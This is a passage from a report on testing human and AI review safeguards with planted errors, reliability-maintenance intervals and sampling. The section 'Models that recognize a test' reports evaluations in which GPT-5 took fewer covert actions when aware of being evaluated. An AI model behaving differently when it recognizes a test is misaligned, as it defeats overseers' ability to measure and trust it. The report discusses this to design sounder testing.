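He and colleagues also gave the same rules and numbers to an AI model, gpt-6-luna, which found 342 of the 553 faults. When given a calculator, which it seldom used, it found 319. In 127 of its 211 misses without the calculator, the model correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different comparison. Counting those rejections as successes raises its score from 62 to 85 percent. The pipe company should decide in advance whether to count them, since a flag for the wrong reason can lead to the wrong repair.

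The model was also inconsistent, giving the same verdict in all five runs without the calculator on only 396 of 504 test items. An AI reviewer at the pipe company would read each report once, so the tester should score its first answer, not the best of several. Ordinary software that applies an exact rule gives the same answer every time, but He and colleagues could turn only 54 of 243 research claims into rules that their program could check against the evidence. Likewise, the company can write an exact rule for a missing order but not for a misread report.

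A safeguard that flags everything would catch every planted error, so the test also needs clean items. Neither the program nor the model raised a false alarm on 19 clean items, but a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of nearly 15 percent would have a one in 20 chance of raising none. At the pipe company, that rate would produce almost 3,000 false flags a year.

The most useful clean cases, those without faults, are the ones that look suspicious. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, tested an AI system that checks the results of software for validating crystal structures. They took batches of 200 files, planted faults that produced no error message in some, and left 15 unchanged, including some that looked odd for legitimate reasons. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faulty batches and on clean ones, was 0.92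 for their system and 0.82 for a simpler agent with the same tools. A model that received the same evidence but couldn't rerun anything missed almost all the faults. However, the test didn't include faults that leave every count within its normal range.

Human reviewers can miss nearly all the errors in a paper. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted 36 errors in an AI-written research paper and gave eight people an hour each to review it. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the AI's work records and an AI assistant that could search them, and found an average of 3.5 each, about a tenth of the total.

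The groups were very small. The first group also wasn't allowed to use AI tools, so the study can't separate the value of the records from the value of the assistant. The percentages depend on how the researchers chose the errors. They started with 75 suggestions from an AI and dropped the duplicates, the easy ones and those that were almost impossible to find in an hour. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the second group did better than it is of how many real errors either group would miss. Planted errors are useful for this kind of comparison, and the pipe company could use them to test whether the engineer does better with the inspection photographs or with more time.

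### What a partial test leaves out

Even a test with plenty of errors can miss whole kinds of failure. If the tester puts planted reports straight into the cross-check's database, the test is quick but can't reveal that a site's reports no longer arrive there. Test coverage is the share of the ways a safeguard can fail that a test would reveal. Barnes and colleagues point out that modern relays' self-tests can't detect wrong settings or faults in the input and output sections.

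Suppose the company's test every 0.2 years reveals 80 percent of the ways the cross-check can fail, and a full review every 3 years reveals the rest. If all these ways are equally common, then with coverage c, test interval T₁ and review interval T₂,

unavailability ≈ c × T₁/(2M) + (1 − c) × T₂/(2M) = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 75% = 19%

The exact formula gives 17 percent. Either way, nearly two missed defects a year get past the cross-check, instead of one every two years. The company would have little reason to suspect this, because its tests would keep passing. After three years of clean tests, there is still a 26 percent chance that the cross-check has failed in a way the test can't reveal.

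Testing more often barely helps, because 15 of the 19 percentage points of unavailability come from failures that the test never finds. Raising coverage to 95 percent lowers unavailability to 8.5 percent, and doing a full review every year instead of every three years lowers it to 9 percent. Both changes together lower it to 6 percent.

Carrone describes a similar mix of partial and full tests for the safety systems of particle accelerators, with checks of easily damaged parts at least every six months and tests of the safety functions every year. He also cites a Shell standard under which some systems with strictly controlled changes need a full test only every 8 to 12 years. With a full review every 10 years, the pipe company's cross-check would be out of action about 39 percent of the time.

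To measure coverage, the tester can re-create each failure on the worksheet, one at a time on a copy, and count how many the usual test reveals. Common failures should count for more than rare ones. The worksheet may be incomplete, so it helps to compare it with someone else's list. Ferris and Bonilla compared their operator's checks with four published sets of security risks and rules, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82 percent, though this doesn't show that the checks worked.

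### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used planted errors. Real bombs are extremely rare in passengers' bags, so X-ray screeners would get almost no feedback from real threats alone. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the set of images that the UK approves for its equipment. Cleaning up after a test is easy because the threat exists only in the image.

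The airport records how many of the projected threats each screener detects. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report an average detection rate of 88 percent at one European airport, and 80 to 90 percent in earlier studies. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below the minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

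Threat image projection is also meant to improve the screeners' work. People miss a larger share of threats when threats are very rare, and projecting extra ones makes them more common. An engineer who finds a planted error every few days may well read more carefully than one who finds nothing for months. If so, the measured score holds only while the planting continues. If the company plants errors during one announced week a year, the result is weak evidence of how well engineers catch errors in the other 51 weeks.

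Even at airports, some planted threats look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. Of these, 34 percent had either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for threats projected into bags. The screeners knew that every image contained a projected threat, so these figures probably overstate how many they would recognize as artificial at work. But if a third of the planted errors at the pipe company were so obviously artificial that catching them proved nothing, the tester would need to plant 90 instead of 59.

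Testing is more complicated at airports where software clears simple X-ray images so that no screener has to look at them. The European Union's aviation security rules forbid such software to clear an image that contains a projected threat. The pipe company has a similar arrangement if the AI picks the doubtful cases for the engineer. Suppose the tester plants 60 misleading reports, the AI passes 40 of them to the engineer, and the engineer catches 36. The company needs to know both that the engineer caught 90 percent of the misleading reports the AI passed on and that the AI and the engineer together caught only 60 percent of those planted.

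### Tests that cause failures

Testing a relay can also do damage. Technicians have to test relays by hand because the relays' self-tests are incomplete. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence, though they don't give a rate, that this maintenance then becomes the main source of hidden failures because a technician may forget to restore the original settings.

The same thing could easily happen to the cross-check. A tester might send the flags to a test mailbox to avoid disturbing staff, then forget to switch them back. The next test would still pass, because it would look for the flag in the test mailbox. Suppose this happens in one test out of 100 and only the full review every 3 years reveals it. This mistake alone would put the cross-check out of action about 7 percent of the time with five tests a year, and about half the time with weekly tests. Carrone also warns that testing too often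 makes human errors more likely.

The simplest remedy is to run the test with the live settings. If that isn't possible, the tester can restore those settings after the test, plant one more error, and check whether the flag reaches the usual mailbox. Carrone's list of what a proof test must cover includes confirming that the system works after the test.

An automatic check can do harm even when no technician makes a mistake, especially if it can act on what it finds. In the most serious incident that Ferris and Bonilla describe, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the practice's operations. A failure-finding test should therefore alert someone and leave the repair to them. If a repair has to be automatic, Carrone recommends limiting the number of attempts, for example to three.

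### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 was less likely to take covert actions in the samples where it showed awareness of being evaluated. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

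In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings. It added that readers should interpret the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

These findings concern a model's own conduct, and a model that only reads inspection reports may have no reason to treat a test differently. But if it does, catching 59 out of 59 planted errors shows only how well it performs when it recognizes a test. The company can compare this score with the share of real errors the model caught, once it has used other methods to find the ones the model missed. With ten missed defects a year, the company will need several years to collect enough real errors to detect a difference, unless the difference is large.

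## Catching controls that weaken slowly

One planted error can show that the pipe company's cross-check has stopped, but the engineer who rereads doubtful reports is harder to test. Suppose the engineer catches 90 percent of misread reports at first, and that rate falls by 2.5 percentage points a month. After a year the engineer would catch only 60 percent, but would still pass a test with a single planted error more often than not.

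A failure-finding test also detects this decline too late. If the company counts catching only 60 percent of the errors as failure, the engineer will pass all year while missing an average of 25 percent, compared with 10 percent at the start. The interval formula doesn't apply either, because it assumes full protection until the control fails and none afterwards.

### The P-F interval

RCM uses condition checks, which NAVAIR calls on-condition tasks, for gradual failures. Maintainers repair any item that shows a potential failure and leave the others in service until the next inspection. The P-F interval is the time from the first detectable sign to the functional failure.

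Gary West, who has maintained nuclear facilities for decades, gives the example on Reliabilityweb of a structure held together by twelve bolts that operators can't see. It may collapse if any four come apart. The potential failure is a bolt that has started to loosen, and the functional failure is the collapse. Analysts estimate that the collapse comes two years after the loosening starts.

For the engineer, the company sets a warning level at a catch rate of 80 percent and decides that 60 percent is unacceptable. The rate falls to 80 percent after four months and 60 percent after twelve, so the P-F interval is eight months. The company doesn't need to know when the decline will begin. NAVAIR points out that a failure can start at random and still have a consistent P-F interval, because the interval depends on how the failure progresses once it has started.

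According to West, such a check is feasible only if there is a clear sign of potential failure, the P-F interval is reasonably consistent, it is practical to check at shorter intervals than that, and a warning leaves enough time to act.

### How often to check

A common rule in RCM is to check at half the P-F interval, which would mean every four months for the engineer. West considers this adequate for low risks but not for serious ones, or for inspections that can easily overlook the sign. For those he recommends the Navy manual's formulas:

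test interval = P-F interval / n

n = ln(acceptable chance of missing the decline) / ln(1 − chance that one test detects it)

Here n is the number of tests that must fit into the P-F interval. If one test detects the decline with probability θ, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the acceptable chance of missing the decline and solving for n gives the second formula.

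In West's example, an inspector has a 90 percent chance of noticing a loose bolt at each inspection, and the owner accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance that every inspection misses it. This requires five inspections in two years, or one every 0.4 years. With one inspection a year, the chance of missing it would be 1 in 100.

Suppose each test of the engineer has a 70 percent chance of detecting the decline, and the company accepts a 2 percent chance of missing it. Then

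n = ln(0.02) / ln(0.3) = 3.25

which the company rounds up to 4, so it tests every two months. Under the half-interval rule, only two tests would fit into the eight months, and the chance of missing the decline would be 9 percent.

The 70 percent chance of detection assumes about 50 planted errors per test. An engineer who catches 90 percent misses five on average, and one who catches 80 percent misses ten. If the company raises the alarm at nine or more misses, it wrongly suspects the better engineer about 6 percent of the time and detects the worse one 69 percent of the time (5 and 70 percent by the usual normal approximation). With 100 errors per test, the chance of detection rises to about 90 percent, so a test every four months is enough. Either way, the company plants 300 errors a year, a little more than one per working day.

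NAVAIR advises that using the earliest detectable sign as the warning level gives the longest interval between inspections. But a small drop in a catch rate is hard to distinguish from bad luck, so an early warning level can require more tests. In the table, the test stays at 50 errors with an alarm at nine misses.

| Warning level | P-F interval | Chance that one test detects it | Tests needed | Time between tests |
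|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10 months | 33% | 10 | 1 month |
| 80% | 8 months | 69% | 4 | 2 months |
| 75% | 6 months | 91% | 2 | 3 months |
| 70% | 4 months | 98% | 1 | 4 months |

The last row has only one test, which may come when the catch rate is already close to 60 percent, and the company would then have no time left to react. To leave time for a correction, NAVAIR subtracts the time it needs before dividing. If finding and training another reviewer takes two months, the interval at the 80 percent level becomes (8 − 2)/4 months, or about six weeks.

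The formula is cautious in one way, because it treats every test as though the engineer were still at the warning level, when the engineer is more likely to fail later tests as the catch rate falls. If the four tests come when the catch rate is 80, 75, 70 and 65 percent, the chance that all of them miss the decline is around one in a million. But this holds only if the tests are independent. An engineer who has learned to recognize planted reports will pass all four for the same reason, no matter how many other reports go unread.

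For hidden failures, NAVAIR lets analysts accept a larger chance of missing the decline if the control is unlikely to be needed. They set the limit by dividing the acceptable chance of a multiple failure by the probability that the control will be needed. If misread reports reached the engineer in only one year out of 20, a 2 percent limit would rise to 40 percent. At the pipe company, such reports arrive throughout the year, so the limit stays at about 2 percent.

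### Adding up the evidence

With six tests a year, an engineer whose skill hasn't declined will fail one about every three years by chance. Each test is also judged on its own. An engineer who misses seven, eight and eight errors in three successive tests passes all three, although someone with a 90 percent catch rate would miss 23 or more in total only about 3 percent of the time.

A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by keeping a running score. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954. For the engineer, the score starts at zero and changes after every planted error:

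new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 6 for a miss, or − 1 for a catch)

The points reflect how strongly each result favors a catch rate of 80 percent over one of 90. A miss is twice as likely at 80 percent (ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69), while a catch is slightly less likely (ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12), so a miss moves the score about six times as far as a catch. The score can't go below zero, because a good year would then build up credit that could hide a later decline.

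At a catch rate of 90 percent, ten planted errors lower the score by three points on average, so it stays near zero. At 80 percent, they raise it by four points. If the company plants 25 errors a month and sets the alarm at a score of 40, it can expect a false alarm about once in ten years. A sudden drop to 80 percent would trigger the alarm after about 85 planted errors on average, or three and a half months. If the catch rate instead fell by 2.5 percentage points a month, the alarm would typically come after about five months, when the rate was a little below 80 percent. The company would then have about seven months before the rate reached 60 percent. A lower alarm level would give faster warnings but more false alarms.

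### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

The chart compares the engineer with a fixed catch rate of 90 percent, so a decline of 2.5 points a month adds up to ten points after four months and 30 after a year. Comparing each month with the one before would hide the slow decline the company is looking for. With 25 planted errors a month, the difference between two months has a standard deviation of 8.5 points even if the engineer's underlying catch rate hasn't changed, so a drop of 2.5 points looks like ordinary variation. To have a 70 percent chance of detecting the drop from 90 to 87.5 percent, the company would have to plant about 1,500 errors in each of the two months.

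A baseline that updates itself has a milder form of the same weakness. If the software recalculates the "normal" catch rate from the last three months, the standard falls as the engineer's catch rate falls.

The company should therefore measure the baseline early, ideally before the engineer starts working with the AI, and use more planted errors than in a routine test. With 200 planted errors, the margin of error on a 90 percent catch rate is about four points either way. The planted errors also have to stay equally difficult. If the tester uses the subtle ones first, the engineer may get worse while the score stays the same. The company can avoid this by drawing the baseline and later errors at random from one large pool. If the reports change, for example because inspectors switch to a new form, it makes sense to set a new baseline, but someone should record the reason and keep the old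 one.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The steady decline in the example is invented. Few studies have directly measured how people's unaided performance changes after they start using AI. The most discussed measurements come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The clinics were part of a trial that turned the AI on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

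The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using the AI with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so another change that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex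 barely changed the result.

The drop also varied widely between clinics and doctors. At the clinic with the highest initial rate, it was 12 points, which may partly reflect a return to normal after unusually good months. Five female doctors did about a quarter of the unaided examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Among the 14 male doctors, the drop was 2.9 points and could easily be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

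Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Three of the study's researchers, replying to letters about it, called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

The figures from Budzyń and colleagues illustrate why a baseline should stay fixed. After the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with it and 22.4 percent without it. Someone with only these two numbers would conclude that the AI improved detection by about three points. But both rates are lower than the 28.4 percent from before the AI arrived, although the difference for the AI-assisted examinations could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that many randomized trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors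 in the comparison group had already used it.

A newer study found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The first phase gave each doctor a fixed baseline. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

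| Phase | Experienced doctors | Inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After the AI was removed | 27.2% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last, but the study can't rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28 to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

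Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline could therefore be real but temporary. The pipe company's engineer works alongside the AI all year, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but doctors may also improve for other reasons over three years. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The evidence is strong enough to justify monitoring the engineer but much too weak to predict how fast the catch rate will fall.

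### Lost skill and lost attention

An engineer may catch fewer errors because they have lost skill or because they habitually accept the AI's decisions. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in a letter about the Polish study. They use "automation bias" to mean that a clinician defers to an AI suggestion even when it is wrong. "Skill reallocation" takes longer and happens when people practice a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other things. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the abilities people need when the tool fails or misleads them.

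There is some evidence for both. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews research in which people accepted wrong outputs uncritically, especially when they had little individual accountability. It also cites an OECD synthesis of studies on generative AI, several of which found that people did better while they had access to the AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research that found experts also rely on AI too much, especially on tasks slightly outside their expertise.

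*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes aviation findings that pilots largely kept their manual skills but got worse at noticing problems, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If this applies to reviewers, the engineer might still write good repair orders while missing more defects. But according to the paper, the field evidence for lost skill consists of one contested observational study, the aviation findings and some small or correlational results.

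In interviews for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinicians and physicists described losing sharpness in manual planning and quality checks. Some clinicians deferred to the AI even when their experience suggested otherwise. These self-reports can't show how fast skills decline, and people who have stopped paying attention may be slow to notice the change in themselves.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The pipe company could do this by showing the AI's wrong label on half of the errors it plants and no label on the other half. If the engineer catches 90 percent without the label but only 65 percent with it, the engineer still has the skill, but the label is misleading them. The company could then hide the label until the engineer has recorded a judgment. If both rates have fallen, practice is more likely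 to help. Each half needs its own baseline and chart, and warnings will take longer because each chart covers only half as many errors.

### How agent-written code ages

A software control can weaken as people and AI agents keep changing it, and a poor change can make the next one riskier. If agents wrote the pipe company's cross-check and keep extending it, the code might slowly deteriorate while still passing its tests.

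The benchmark *SlopCodeBench* (March 2026) gave 15 coding agents 36 problems that required them to extend their own programs repeatedly. Structural erosion, meaning that complexity builds up in a few parts of the code, increased in 77 percent of the runs, and redundant code increased in about as many. Human-written programs in 473 open-source projects deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. Instructions to write good code reduced initial erosion and redundancy by up to a third but did not slow their growth. Such instructions would delay the warning without lengthening the P-F interval, the time between warning and failure.

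Studies of real projects give less clear results. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects from the day each project accepted them until the end of 2025. When every contribution counted equally, developers were about 17 percent less likely to modify a line from an agent than one from a person at any given time. When every line counted equally, so that a few huge contributions dominated, there was no significant difference.

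*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 agent-created files with 508 human-created files from the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. People made 83 percent of the changes to the agents' files. Sawada and colleagues warn against taking few changes as a sign of quality, because developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or nobody may be using it.

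The purpose of code changes may be more informative than their number. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that, across 182 projects, agents' code was changed about as often as other code, but its rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46 percent higher. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the project tended to have more corrective work the next month. Projects that accepted more changes without review also had more corrective work, roughly 6 percent more for every additional ten percentage points of unreviewed changes. These are associations, and projects that skip reviews may also differ in other ways.

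Sawada and colleagues had found the opposite for bug fixes, which made up 12 percent of the changes to agents' files and 17 percent of those to people's files. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers classify the purpose of a change. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tried different classification methods on their earlier data. AI models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, but keyword rules did much worse. Whether the data supported Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depended on the method. However, Xia and Miller had checked their own method, which combined rules with an AI model, against 100 hand-labeled changes and found close agreement.

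Treating related observations as independent can also create an apparent decline. For one agent, Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers modified its code sooner than people's code if each line counted as separate evidence. Only 3 showed this once Rahman and colleagues accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. The engineer's chart could mislead in the same way if 25 planted errors all came from one inspector's reports, because a single unfamiliar phrase could cause a whole month of misses.

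The number of changes is therefore a poor sign that the cross-check is weakening. The company could instead measure the complexity of the code after each update and compare it with that of the first version. But none of these studies establishes how long a given amount of erosion takes to cause a failure, so they don't provide a P-F interval. Rising complexity is a good reason to have someone review or simplify the code, but the company still needs to test the cross-check after every change.

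### When the decline is too fast or too irregular

NAVAIR requires analysts to consider another kind of task if they can't establish a reasonable and consistent P-F interval. Some variation is acceptable. In the manual's example, intervals of 650, 700 and 920 hours are close enough to use one schedule for all items. When intervals vary widely and safety is at stake, analysts should use the shortest.

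The Polish results show how uncertain the P-F interval is for reviewers. Taken at face value, they mean doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth within three months. The same relative decline would take an engineer's rate from 90 to 71 percent. At that speed the P-F interval would be about three months instead of eight, and the company would have to test every three or four weeks. But the study compares two averages, so nobody can tell whether the doctors declined steadily or dropped in the first few weeks and then stayed level, in which case there would be no P-F interval to use.

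A company with many reviewers could estimate the interval from its own results. NAVAIR gives a formula for this, based on the share of declines that the existing tests caught in time:

P-F interval = current test interval × ln(1 − share caught in time) / ln(1 − chance that one test detects a decline)

If each test had a 30% chance of missing a detectable decline, and tests every two months caught 19 of 20 declines before they became unacceptable, the P-F interval (the time from when a decline becomes detectable to when it becomes unacceptable) would be about 2 × ln(0.05)/ln(0.3), or five months. A company with one engineer will never collect 20 declines, so it would have to rely on judgment or other companies' data.

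If some engineers decline over a year and others within a month, tests have to be roughly weekly to catch the fastest declines. At 50 planted errors per test, that is 2,600 a year, far too many for a person who also has real reports to read. It might be practical for an AI reviewer, since software can process 50 planted reports every night. NAVAIR similarly suggests built-in sensors where people would have to inspect too often.

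NAVAIR also recommends looking for a different sign that appears earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. The pipe company could record how long the engineer keeps each report open and whether they open the attachments. These records are available every day and need no planted errors, but they are ambiguous, because a shorter reading time may mean the engineer has become more skilled. Before relying on them, the company would have to check that reading time and the share of attachments opened fall before the catch rate does.

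Some declines have no useful early sign, for example when a new engineer takes over or the number of doubtful reports doubles after a storm. The company knows about such events, so it can plant errors immediately after each one, as it does after updates to the cross-check.

For declines with no warning signs, the company could schedule regular practice without AI, as Van de Sande and colleagues recommend for doctors. In RCM terms, this is like reworking a part at a fixed age. But NAVAIR requires an identifiable wear-out age for such rework, and nobody has established one for reviewers. If the company can't show that practice keeps the catch rate up, it should change the task to depend less on one person's attention, for example by having two engineers read the riskiest reports separately before either sees the AI's decision.

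## Checking finished outputs before their outcomes are known

Rerunning the cross-check over old reports finds defects the AI has already missed, which testing the safeguards doesn't do. But the cross-check needs an independent list of defects, such as the inspectors' ticked boxes, and many AI outputs have no such list. Suppose the pipe company had none, and last year's ten missed defects were among the 19,810 reports filed as needing no action. An engineer who can reread ten reports an hour would need almost 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to reread them all.

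### Estimating errors without reading anything

The easiest way to estimate the error rate uses the AI's own confidence in each answer, a number between 0 and 1. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed one such method, average thresholded confidence. Someone first checks a batch of answers by hand, say 1,000, and finds 50 wrong. They then set a threshold that 50 of the 1,000 answers fall below, perhaps 0.8. If 8 percent of the next month's answers fall below 0.8, the estimated error rate for that month is 8 percent. The answers below the threshold aren't necessarily the wrong ones, because the method only matches the number of answers below the threshold to the number of errors.

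In tests on images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work for every kind of change. To determine the error rate from the new inputs alone, one must assume something about how the right answers depend on them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the same input still has the same right answer.

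At the pipe company, a new safety rule would make this assumption false. Suppose pipes used to need repair after losing 30 percent of their wall thickness, and now need it after losing 20 percent. The inspectors write the same reports, and the AI files them with the same confidence, so the estimated error rate doesn't change. If 100 reports a year describe losses between the two limits, the AI now misses 110 defects a year instead of 10.

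Another problem is that high overall accuracy can hide missed defects when defects are rare. The AI gives the right answer for 99.95 percent of reports, but an AI that never opened an order would still be right for 99 percent, so the company needs to know the share of defects the AI catches. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) estimates this share by adjusting the AI's confidence separately for each type of answer. On three image classification tasks, its estimates of overall accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but its estimates of the share caught were off by an average of 15.8 points.

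An error of that size could make a 95 percent catch rate look like 79 percent, and 10 missed defects look like 42. The estimate might be more accurate for the company's choice between "order" and "no action", since one of the three tasks had 100 possible answers. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labeled sample whenever the link between confidence and correctness may have changed, so someone still has to read some reports.

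### Rereading at random or by risk

Suppose the engineer spends 50 hours rereading 500 of the 19,810 reports, chosen at random. If there are 10 missed defects in all the reports, the engineer will find none of them 77 percent of the time. Finding none is weak evidence, because it would still happen 5 percent of the time if there were about 117. If the engineer finds one, the estimated total is about 40, since the sample included only one report in 40. The estimate is right on average over many years, but in any single year it will be 0, about 40 or more.

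The company can find more misses if it knows which reports are likely to have them. It might give higher risk scores to long reports, reports with attachments the AI didn't open, and reports by inspectors who often leave out measurements. It shouldn't rely only on the AI's confidence, which can be high even when the AI misread the report. If 8 of the 10 misses are in the 1,000 reports with the highest risk scores, rereading a random 500 of those finds 4 misses on average, with less than a 1 percent chance of finding none.

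Those four finds don't mean that 0.8 percent of all reports contain a miss, which would make 158. Each find has to count according to how likely the engineer was to reread that report:

estimated errors = sum, over all errors found, of 1 / (probability of rereading that report)

The engineer had a 50 percent chance of rereading each risky report, so each miss found counts as two and the estimate is eight. The other two misses were in low-risk reports, which the engineer didn't reread, so no weighting can correct for them. If a new model version starts to miss defects in short, ordinary reports, the estimate could fall while the true number rises. The engineer therefore has to reread some low-risk reports too.

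| How the engineer divides 500 rereads | Errors found, on average | Average estimate of all errors | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, at random | 0.25 | 10 | 20 |
| 500 risky | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 400 risky, 100 low-risk | 3.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 160 risky, 340 low-risk | 1.3 | 10 | 12 |

Rereading 400 risky reports and 100 others finds about 13 times as many errors as random rereading, but the estimate of total errors is no more precise. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low-risk reports, where each error found would count as 188. The last row shows the best split for estimating the total, but it requires spending two-thirds of the time on reports that almost never contain an error. Since each error found at the pipe company can prevent a leak, it makes sense to reread mostly risky reports and combine the low-risk results over several years. Someone also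 has to record each report's probability of being selected when drawing the sample, and the weights will be wrong if the engineer later swaps a dull report for a more interesting one.

An AI can help choose what to reread. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared how a panel of language models and the paper's author judged 500 translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The author found errors in 190 of them, but warns that this isn't the general error rate, because the sample deliberately included more cases useful for diagnosis. The panel caught 97 percent of these errors, but also marked about a third of the sound translations as faulty.

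At the same rates, a panel would flag about 6,500 of the pipe company's reports, including nearly all the missed defects. That would cut the rereading from 2,000 hours to 650. The panel might do worse on these reports, however, because language models tend to share errors and one model has already missed these defects.

### How much a reread finds

So far we have assumed that the engineer recognizes every missed defect on rereading it, which is too optimistic. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that produces data for AI agents from professional sources. The system normally has each reference analysis reproduced independently and compares the results. To measure how much a simpler check would miss, the researchers took 133 finance and law defects that this comparison had exposed and gave the unrepaired analyses to a simple inspector.

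The inspector found 57 percent of the defects and missed 32 percent entirely. In the remaining cases, it flagged the right item but described the wrong problem. The missed defects were often serious, and repairing them changed the core conclusion in 29 of 42 cases. The inspector caught most numerical errors and cases of missing evidence, but it missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The sample contains only defects that reproduction had found, so it can't show what reproduction misses.

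To reproduce a short inspection report, the engineer only has to decide before seeing the AI's decision, which takes little more work than checking it. Reproducing a long analysis could double the work.

The result also depends on how many facts the reviewer looks up. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. It caught none of the planted defects without looking anything up, 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Each number of lookups was tested on only 25 defective drafts, and according to the paper, the results don't directly apply to people.

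The first lookup was the most productive, partly because the reviewer chose the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have. With 900 lookups, a reviewer could therefore make one in each of 900 drafts and find almost three times as many errors as by checking 100 drafts completely. This works well for finding errors, but an estimate of the total has to allow for those the reviewer overlooked. If planted errors show that the engineer recognizes 57 percent of missed defects, each defect found among the risky reports should count as 1/(0.5 × 0.57), or about 3.5, instead of 2.

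### What two reviewers both missed

Planted errors may be easier to recognize than real ones. Comparing the errors that two reviewers find avoids the need for planted ones and can still give an estimate of how many both missed, though it doubles the reading time. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection has left behind.

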